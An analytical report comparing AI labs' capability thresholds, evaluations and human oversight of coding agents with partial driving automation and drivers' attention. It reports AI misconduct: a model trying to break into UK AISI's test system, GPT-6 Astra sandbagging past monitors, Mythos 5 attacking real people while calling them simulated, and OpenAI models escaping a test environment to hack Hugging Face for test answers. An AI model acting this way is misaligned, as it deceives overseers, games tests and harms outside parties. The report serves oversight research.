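| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 times |

These figures can't show whether Anthropic is above or below the threshold of two. If the company acts only when its central estimate reaches two, 1.9 is too low. If it acts when it can no longer rule out a doubling, it should have acted already. Anthropic's policy sets a precise threshold, but the choice between these two rules matters more than refining that number.

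The baselines also differ. Anthropic's threshold compares the current pace with what the company would expect without significant help from AI. METR's comparison uses an earlier period, when researchers may already have had some useful help from AI. If they did, the comparison would understate the acceleration relative to a period without such help.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7 (80 per cent of the extra 0.9). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. But the 80 per cent is a judgement rather than a measurement, because METR had no comparison group of similar researchers without AI.

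Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it took no payment from Anthropic. This makes its review more credible than a company's own verdict, but readers still have to trust METR on the redacted evidence.

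Because of the same difficulty, Anthropic declared in November that the acceleration threshold had been met for the company as a whole but not by Claude Mythos 5.2.

### OpenAI's records of delegated research

OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement also refer to research staff and the pace of progress. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra gives no rating for self-improvement, but the company has published more about how its researchers use agents.

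OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed research tasks without anyone stepping in. It groups the tasks by how long they would take a person.

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These are real tasks that researchers wanted done, which makes them better evidence about research than most benchmarks. They also indicate much weaker performance than METR's suite does. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups and fitting METR's curve to the October figures gives a horizon of about 2.2 hours, whereas METR's suite had already given Opus 4.6 about 12 hours. The comparison is rough because the models, tasks and scoring all differ, but METR's warnings about tidy tasks would lead one to expect a gap in this direction.

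Success also varied greatly by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved checking training runs, but at only 25 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. The average success rate therefore depends heavily on which tasks researchers delegate. With the same agents, it would be 52 per cent if researchers delegated equal numbers of these two kinds of task, and about 66 per cent if three-quarters were checks on training runs.

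OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October. The rise could therefore come from better models, better choices about what to delegate, or both, as The Rundown AI notes. Testing the March and October agents on the same sample of tasks would separate the two effects.

In earlier figures from September, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had needed human intervention, according to The Rundown AI, and OpenAI's charts left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. For example, if 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 50 per cent, though the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent.

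OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40 per cent. In a team of ten, that means the six who remained would value their agents at about four colleagues, or two-thirds of a colleague each. OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement is equivalent to giving every researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The survey suggests that the agents were approaching that level, but the question was hypothetical and didn't ask respondents to compare agents with a mid-career engineer.

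The amount of agent activity is a weaker guide. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. Agents working on a bad idea would add as much to this total as agents working on a good one. In interviews, researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement. They said people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

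Google DeepMind's acceleration level requires similar evidence, because a model reaches that level only if it has already sped up AI progress substantially. METR's eleven-week assessment covered only Anthropic, so it can't show whether Google or OpenAI has sped up by a similar amount.

### Worn-out tests, staff opinion and cheating

A test stops being informative when models pass nearly all of it. Suppose one model passes 28 of the 31 longest tasks in METR's suite and another passes 30. If two of the tasks are broken, the weaker model may really have only one more failure than the stronger one. With so few failures, small problems with the tasks can greatly change the estimated horizon.

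Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive because skilled people must spend days on each one and evaluators must pay for an agent's computing time over many attempts. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes how rising computing costs and the pace of development were putting pressure on the researchers who test models, while capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

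As benchmarks become too easy for new models, labs rely more on their staff's opinions. Researchers notice things that benchmarks miss, such as whether an agent understands why an experiment failed. But they may also remember a few impressive successes better than many small failures, and they rarely know how long the same work would have taken without AI. They also have a conflict of interest, because they work for the company whose plans depend on the result. Using outside interviewers can reduce the conflict of interest but not the other problems.

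Cheating can inflate a model's score. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built a monitor to detect cheating in its capability tests and treats the number of cases found as a minimum, because the monitor may miss some. In one cybersecurity test, a setup mistake had made the task impossible, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing system. The attempt did no damage, but a model that succeeded in something similar could pass a test without solving the task.

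Cheating and tidy tasks make a model look more capable than it is, while weak scaffolds make it look less capable, and these errors may not cancel out.

### Models that suspect a test

Evaluators want a model to behave as it would in ordinary use, which is harder to achieve if the model can tell that it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96 per cent of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which examines whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that help people monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

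The 96 per cent figure doesn't mean that the model behaved differently in those cases, since it might have considered that it was being tested and carried on as usual. The figure would also be less worrying if the model suspected a test just as often during real work, because it then couldn't reliably save its good behaviour for tests.

Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state to check whether the model treated a situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more meant that the tools had linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice or action. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*,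 objects that Anthropic barely estimates how the model's behaviour changed, or whether it changed for better or worse. Without those estimates, readers can't tell how much to discount the company's results.

Test awareness affects the thresholds differently. Anthropic's high-stakes threshold depends on autonomy and subterfuge, and the company's case for safety at that level may rest partly on signs that its models don't tend to deceive people. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would undermine that evidence. For the research thresholds, test awareness is a problem if the model sandbags, or deliberately does badly, but a model that knows it is being tested may still try its best.

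OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without its monitors noticing when researchers pushed it to evade them. This doesn't show that Astra tends to sandbag, and in OpenAI's other tests, it respected safety restrictions better than its predecessor did. But when a model can sandbag undetected, a low score is weaker evidence that it can't do something. Records of real work are a useful check, because a model that failed research tests but made a lab's research much faster would be hard to overlook.

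A model may also mistake real life for a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that doing so would harm real people. The paper therefore recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model claims to believe that nothing is real. This is sound advice, because otherwise a model's unsupported reasoning could excuse almost any result.

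### Whether thresholds predict harm

No published study appears to have tested whether models that cross an autonomy threshold go on to cause more severe harm than those that don't. The thresholds rest instead on arguments about how harm could happen. Those arguments may be right, but they don't show that a lab has set its threshold at the right level.

Such a study is very difficult because the outcomes are rare. If 20 models crossed a threshold and each had a 14 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none (0.86²⁰). Ruling out a risk of 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 models with no catastrophe. Models from the same lab tend to share training methods and therefore flaws, so 20 of them provide less evidence than 20 independent cases.

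Researchers could instead study smaller, more frequent events, such as an agent using a password without permission. If models with higher scores did this more often in the same setting, the scores would have some predictive validity. The setting would have to stay the same because stronger models often get wider access, which gives them more opportunities to do damage. But a link with minor incidents might not hold for catastrophes, which could require planning and concealment that minor incidents don't.

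It is easier to check whether a capability test gives early warning of faster AI progress. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 well below its human researchers, yet by November the company had declared its acceleration threshold met. One case can't establish a general rule, and Anthropic didn't design its comparison with researchers to forecast the pace of progress. But many copies of an agent that couldn't replace a single scientist may still speed up a whole lab, and a test of one copy working alone would miss this.

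## What records of cars and AI agents in use show

At SAE level 2, a driver has to watch the road the whole time, and a developer whose coding agent asks before every command has to decide whether to allow each one. In practice, people often do less. Researchers have filmed drivers of partly automated cars for years. The records for AI agents are newer and come mostly from a company that sells them.

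### Eyes and hands at level 2

A driver at level 2 is also responsible for noticing when the automation fails, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by car insurers, have studied how well drivers do this.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) analysed video of 29 people in the Boston area who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks between 2016 and 2019. The car's Pilot Assist system kept it in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, but drivers were supposed to keep their hands on the wheel. On motorways and similar roads, the drivers were more likely to handle a phone, eat, groom themselves or let go of the wheel with Pilot Assist on than when driving unaided.

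Two groups of ten drivers each did these things more in the second fortnight than in the first. A third group, of nine, did them often from the start. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the third group was distracted for more than 30 per cent of the time it used the system.

Why the third group differed is unclear. Volvo had updated the software twice by then, and the researchers had begun recruiting people who drove more on highways. They also emphasised the system's benefits when training this group, whereas the earlier training had emphasised its limits. In all three groups, drivers chose when to switch Pilot Assist on. If they chose quiet stretches of road, they might have looked at their phones there even without it.

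Automating the steering seems to affect whether drivers keep their hands on the wheel. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers using only adaptive cruise control, which leaves the steering to them, were no more likely to take both hands off the wheel than when driving manually.

### Learning the alarm's timing

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car's Autopilot system checked their attention by sensing whether they were turning the wheel slightly. If it sensed no turning, it showed a message and a flashing light, then sounded tones, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

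The drivers covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. In about half of the cases, the driver had a hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't moving it enough. Only 72 warnings escalated. Sixteen of those ended in a lockout, and one driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts.

Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first warnings rose by 26 per cent and the rate of escalations fell by 64 per cent. Video showed that drivers were looking away and taking both hands off the wheel more often around the warnings, so the fall in escalations did not mean they had become more attentive. They had learned how long they could ignore the road and how to silence the alarm before it escalated. Pnina Gershon, who worked on both studies, calls such responses check behaviours. The MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *NTSB Investigation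 into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (2026) describes them as brief glances that may satisfy a monitor without fully restoring attention.

The Tesla study is small, and the researchers coded the drivers' behaviour only during the warnings and for ten seconds on either side, so it can't show how attentive they were the rest of the time. Cameras that track the driver's eyes would be harder to fool than a sensor in the wheel, but carmakers differ in how well they monitor drivers. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* covers 14 systems, none of which met all of its requirements for driver monitoring. A buyer can't judge a car's monitoring from its SAE level, because level 2 requires the driver to watch but doesn't specify how the car should check.

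### Drivers who take over without being asked

Other records show drivers supervising well. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 clips of 364 drivers taking back control in 99 vehicle models. They reviewed the clips and kept 6,206 in which the driver was simply staying in lane or following another car. In 65.6 per cent of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the system disengaged.

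The danger often continued after the driver took over. Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, which is the gap to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A 30-metre gap closing at 10 metres a second gives three seconds. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged.

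These figures show that taking over helps less the later a driver does it. They don't mean that the drivers made things worse, since a car that is already closing on another keeps getting closer until the braking takes effect.

The clips can't show how often drivers fail to take over when they should, because every clip contains a takeover. The drivers may also be unusual, since the recordings came from the researchers' own cars and from volunteers using openpilot, driver-assistance software that enthusiasts install themselves.

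### What owners think their job is

IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* describes a 2022 survey of about 600 regular users of three partial automation systems. Among Cadillac owners, 53 per cent said they were comfortable treating the car as self-driving, compared with 42 per cent of Tesla owners and 12 per cent of Nissan and Infiniti owners. All three systems are level 2, so the owners had the same duty to supervise.

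Cadillac's system allows hands-free driving, which might explain its high figure, but the figures for Tesla and Nissan differed by 30 percentage points even though both systems required hands on the wheel. Advertising, the quality of the systems and the kinds of people who buy each brand could all contribute. Owners who are comfortable aren't necessarily mistaken, since some may know the rule and think it safe to ignore.

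Level 2 systems also share control in different ways. If the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on, while General Motors' and Tesla's stop centring the car. In *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, which drew on a survey of 1,260 owners, IIHS favoured systems that stay on when the driver steers.

### Crashes and insurance claims

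Partial automation might cause crashes by making drivers less attentive, but it might also prevent enough crashes to compensate. IIHS (2024) reports that, among Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019, those with forward collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 8 per cent fewer insurance claims for damage to other vehicles. Adding Nissan's partial automation, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further reduction. Data on BMWs gave a similar result.

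Insurance claims are an imprecise measure because they don't show whether the system was on. If it was on in a tenth of the situations that normally lead to crashes and prevented a fifth of those crashes, total claims would fall by only 2 per cent. A change that small would be hard to detect in either direction.

Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, tried to avoid this problem by using police reports that separated crashes by type and road. For rear-end crashes, the table compares Nissan Rogues that had ProPILOT Assist with those that had only emergency braking. For the other crash types, it compares them with Rogues that had only lane departure prevention.

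| Type of crash | Motorways and similar roads | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 26% lower | 43% lower |
| Lane departure | 25% lower | 31% lower |

The differences in the first column aren't good evidence that the system prevents crashes, because they were even larger on slow roads, where drivers seldom use ProPILOT Assist. Something else about the cars or their owners must explain at least part of the differences. One possible explanation is headlights, which were generally better on Rogues with ProPILOT Assist. On motorways in the dark, these cars' rate of lane-departure crashes was 43 per cent lower. Cicchino concluded that there is no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. The data don't show that it causes them either, so nobody can yet say how much harm the distraction seen on video does in practice.

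### How long a coding agent works alone

The largest published records of AI agents in use come from Anthropic, which reported in February 2026 on millions of interactions with its models, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. In Claude Code, the agent worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest runs, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January, then became somewhat shorter.

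Because this growth was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out, Anthropic thinks better models weren't the only cause and that users were also coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. This is plausible, but the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, so the company was comparing different groups of people. We also can't tell much about supervision from a 45-minute run, because the user might have watched every command or been away from the computer.

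Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each session and attributed the decisions to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

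Users who knew more about the task gave the agent more to do with each instruction, which led to about five actions for novices and about 12 for experts. Anthropic could verify success in 15 per cent of novices' sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for people rated intermediate or higher, so the experts' longer runs don't look like carelessness. But a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, so users may have looked more expert when the work went smoothly.

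### More automatic approval, more interruption

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share rose to over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary.

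That would be a change in the method of oversight rather than a loss of it, but the figures have other possible explanations. A user who must approve each command can object by refusing it, and so has less need to interrupt. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The data also covered only people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the report had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to let the agent run from the start.

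The most common reason for interrupting Claude, at 32 per cent of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 per cent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing a dangerous action is not among the common reasons Anthropic lists.

The agent also stops itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. In 35 per cent of its stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11 per cent it asked for approval or confirmation. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may be asking unnecessary questions or asking at the wrong moments.

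Anthropic has broader but less detailed data on agents that other companies build on its models. It found that 73 per cent of these agents' individual actions appeared to involve a person in some way, and that only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on the most complex. A model classified the actions and sometimes labelled them as involving a person when none was involved, so the true rates of human involvement are probably lower. But a customer may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

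### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. Anthropic suggests that many do so by reflex. The rate alone can't show this, because if ten requests in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent and someone who never read the requests would approve 100 per cent.

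Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The share fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer, so they may have been less careful. The 89 per cent figure doesn't measure how often the check blocks harmless commands.

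On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making this check, called auto mode, the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Users no longer approve each action unless they choose to, but Claude Code goes back to asking for approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the default for most actions moved from level 5 to level 7, if the check counts as part of the computer. Before the change, a quarter of interactive sessions were already starting with permission checks switched off.

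Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, however, so the comparison also depends on how often each kind was flagged. If the systems flagged 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, the flagged sessions would include about six harmful manual ones and seven harmful auto mode ones, making auto mode slightly worse. Anthropic was also defending a change to its own product, so an independent comparison would be useful.

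### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed developers who use coding agents and kept 203 of 583 responses after removing careless and suspicious ones. They asked separately about reviewing the agent's code and approving its actions. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. So did 67 per cent of the other developers, which isn't a significant difference.

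Some of an agent's actions leave no trace in the code. At the theatre ticket company, an engineer could check every line of the finished fix without learning that the agent had read a file of customers' passwords. Only 20 per cent of the developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

Developers who gave their agents more freedom didn't check actions more closely or use more safeguards. Seventy per cent of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who didn't. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which could have explained it if heavy users both hear of more problems and approve more casually. The answers are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general.

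The survey also found that differences between developers explained about 28 per cent of the variation in how much autonomy they gave AI, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained only about 2 per cent. A rating for a product or a type of task would therefore miss most of the differences in how people use AI.

Independent records of sessions suggest that developers correct their agents. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes two earlier studies. Tang and colleagues examined 11,579 sessions with the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot and found that developers rarely specified the whole task at the start, but refined their requests and managed the agent as it worked. Baumann and colleagues studied 6,000 sessions in command-line tools and found that only 44 per cent of the code agents wrote remained in the final saved version. Some of the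 rest may have been mistakes that people caught, but developers also discard good code when their plans change.

Like some drivers, some users of AI agents are unsure of their role. Lassiter and Bent cite research by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

### Neglect or better-targeted supervision

People who supervise less may be neglecting the job or saving their attention for when it is most needed. If they are saving it, most of their checks should fall where a mistake would do the most harm.

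Coding agents provide evidence for both explanations. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval but only 3 per cent of its requests for permission, which suggests they think harder about the larger decision. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 21 per cent of developers often approved access to passwords and other sensitive files without close review, while 36 per cent did so for access to the internet or outside services. But developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did, whereas better-targeted supervision would lead them to do so less often.

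Selective attention is much harder to justify for drivers at level 2 than for developers supervising AI agents. A developer can often run tests or restore an old version after the agent has finished, but a driver who misses the car ahead braking can't go back and respond. Drivers also can't know which seconds will matter, so one who looks up only when the alarm is due isn't monitoring the traffic.

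Records of cars and AI agents have opposite gaps. Video shows where a driver is looking, but crash data seldom show whether the automation was on. An agent's logs show exactly which settings were on and what the user approved, but not whether the user read it.

Anthropic's change of default could help separate some of these effects. Auto mode became the default for individual and team plans in August, but companies on enterprise plans still had to opt in. Researchers with access to the logs could compare how the rate of harmful actions changed in each group after that date, counting all sessions, not only flagged ones. Enterprise users do different work and some had already adopted auto mode, but the comparison would depend much less on which users chose to stop approving actions themselves.

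## Incidents and disputes in which the classifications mattered

Most lapses of attention in everyday use do no harm. Accounts of individual failures show what can happen when the person watching a system isn't paying attention, or when the system does more than anyone allowed. They also give some idea of whether a level or threshold made a difference.

### The operator in Uber's test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an automated driving system it was still developing. The system was in control, and an operator sat in the driver's seat.

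The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, as Bus & Motorcoach News reports. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's emergency braking and prevented its own system from braking hard immediately, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019). That left the operator as the main safeguard, and she was looking at her phone. She had spent 34 per cent of her time in the vehicle glancing at it, according to SiliconANGLE (2019). That share is similar to the figure for the most distracted group of Volvo drivers in the IIHS study, although this operator's job was to watch the road.

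SAE classifies a feature by the role its maker designed it to play, so a car being developed to drive unsupervised can count as level 4 even with a test operator at the wheel. But the operator in Tempe had to watch the road the whole time, as a level 2 driver must. Knowing only the design level, no one could have told that Herzberg's safety depended on the operator's attention.

The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to monitor the road because of her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Visual Expert, a human factors website, called this choice of probable cause surprising, because the NTSB itself accepts that people are very poor at monitoring automation. If lapses in attention are predictable, a system that depends on constant attention looks more like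 the cause.

NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt called the fatal crash of Uber's automated vehicle "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority (ISHN, *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*). Prosecutors in Arizona had already decided that Uber was not criminally liable.

Uber's staffing supports the critics. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each test car to one, while General Motors' Cruise used two, according to Fortune (2019). If two people each independently looked away 34 per cent of the time, both would be looking away at once only about 12 per cent of the time (0.34 × 0.34). Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact, which would have made the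 operator's attention much less important.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and "in conjunction with"

In February 2026, critics accused OpenAI of leaving out a safeguard that its own classification required. OpenAI had rated a model High for cybersecurity for the first time in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The company had no definitive evidence that the coding model had reached that level, but it couldn't rule this out because the model had passed all three tests used as warning signs, so it applied the rating as a precaution. In one of these tests, the model succeeded at least once in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 of 15 for its predecessor.

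OpenAI's framework links a High cybersecurity rating to safeguards against misalignment when the company uses a model internally on a large scale. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that they were needed only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long harmful tasks without direction, and said the model lacked this ability. It also called the framework's wording ambiguous and promised to clarify it.

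The wording mattered legally because California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large AI companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that violations could cost a company millions of dollars. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

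OpenAI's evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy was thin. It acknowledged that it had no robust test for this ability and no established threshold. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, in which agents complete tasks by typing commands, and on the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. Other results in the system card point in both directions:

- Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out attacks in several stages. In Irregular's other tests, it sometimes gave up or asked for hints when told not to.
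- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model continue to make progress on difficult security tasks after tens of hours.
- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave it 0.88 out of 1 for its ability to sabotage AI research, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. The tasks were short, and Apollo had told the model to commit the sabotage. Apollo warned that such gains could weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on a model's inability.

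OpenAI may have been right about the model, but it used opposite burdens of proof for cybersecurity and autonomy. It assumed that the model had reached the cybersecurity threshold, since it couldn't rule this out, but that it hadn't reached the autonomy threshold, since substitute tests and experts had not found that it had. If OpenAI had applied the cybersecurity rule to autonomy, the lack of a robust autonomy test would have been a reason to add the safeguards.

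OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of coding models for five months, and thought the results suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had little tendency towards misalignment. However, the monitoring examined the model's activity only afterwards, and OpenAI acknowledged that such monitoring couldn't prevent harm well enough to be an adequate safeguard against the risks of internal deployment.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the original wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. The second objection is harder to answer because it applies even if OpenAI's interpretation is correct. A company that decides what a safeguard means only when it would apply has an incentive to choose the narrower reading.

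### The Hugging Face break-in

The argument returned in July, when two OpenAI models escaped from an internal test environment and broke into Hugging Face. One was the newly launched GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a stronger, unreleased model. According to *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models* (Nolan, 2026), the models were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. They reportedly worked on their own for days.

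Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The incident doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability in February, because the models that broke into Hugging Face were newer. But it greatly weakens any claim that OpenAI's latest models lacked it, and OpenAI's substitute tests were not designed to provide such evidence.

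Critics also asked whether the models had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, one above GPT-5.6 Sol's rating of High. Johnston thought that they had, on a plain reading of the framework, but he pointed out that this could be disputed. One route to Critical requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it wasn't clear that the flaws in this case were serious enough. The other requires a model to devise a new strategy for attacking a well-defended target when given only a high-level goal, so people could also argue about what counts as new or well-defended.

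OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating. It called the incident unprecedented and said it would publish a technical report after a review with outside advisers. It later ran tests and argued from them that its normal safeguards would have prevented the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* explains that those safeguards were off as part of the testing procedure. OpenAI's argument is reassuring for customers, but much less so for anyone worried about what happens inside a lab, where researchers have to remove safeguards to measure a model's full ability.

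### What followed Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI soon faced the same question about another model, Astra, which had not taken part in the break-in. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI needs safeguards it considers sufficient while developing a model that reaches Critical, whether or not it plans to release the model. It is supposed to halt further development until it has specified suitable safeguards and security controls.

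OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. By then, in tests led by experts, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in well-protected software and turned them into working attacks. The table shows how OpenAI responded to this and to two incidents.

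| Date in 2026 | Finding or event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| July | Models break into Hugging Face | Pauses research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then reviews them one by one |
| 7 August | Can't rule out Critical for Astra | Pauses Astra work that doesn't meet stricter security rules, and monitors all of its work with tools |
| 18 August | Reports growing risks from its research | Discloses a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models, with its largest planned run still on hold |
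| 28 August | New safety requirements are in place | Restarts a large training run |
| 1 September | Rates Astra Critical | Prepares to release it, with its most advanced cybersecurity abilities limited to a small group of testers |
| 20 September | A model in training reaches the internet | Pauses training again, until 1 October |

OpenAI slowed Astra's development but never stopped it completely. After the two-week pause, OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Whether this satisfied the framework depends on what "halt further development" means. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the framework as requiring OpenAI to slow down until it had the right safeguards, while Fortune (2026) describes a commitment to pause.

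The timing makes OpenAI's compliance hard to judge. It began restricting Astra when it could not rule out the Critical level, more than three weeks before it confirmed the rating, as a precaution should work. But it restarted the large run four days before the confirmation, and when it confirmed the rating, it also announced that its safeguards were good enough for release. The obligation to halt therefore had little practical effect once the rating was official. OpenAI also decides for itself which safeguards are sufficient at this level, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have met a stricter standard.

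It isn't clear how much of the response was due to the rating. OpenAI first restricted its research immediately after the Hugging Face incident, before it evaluated Astra in early August. Fortune reports that OpenAI told reporters the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident. On 1 September, though, OpenAI wrote that it had paused training after the incident to strengthen its systems. The classification had a clearer effect on Astra itself. When OpenAI decided that the model might be Critical, it extended monitoring from training and evaluations to everything Astra did with tools.

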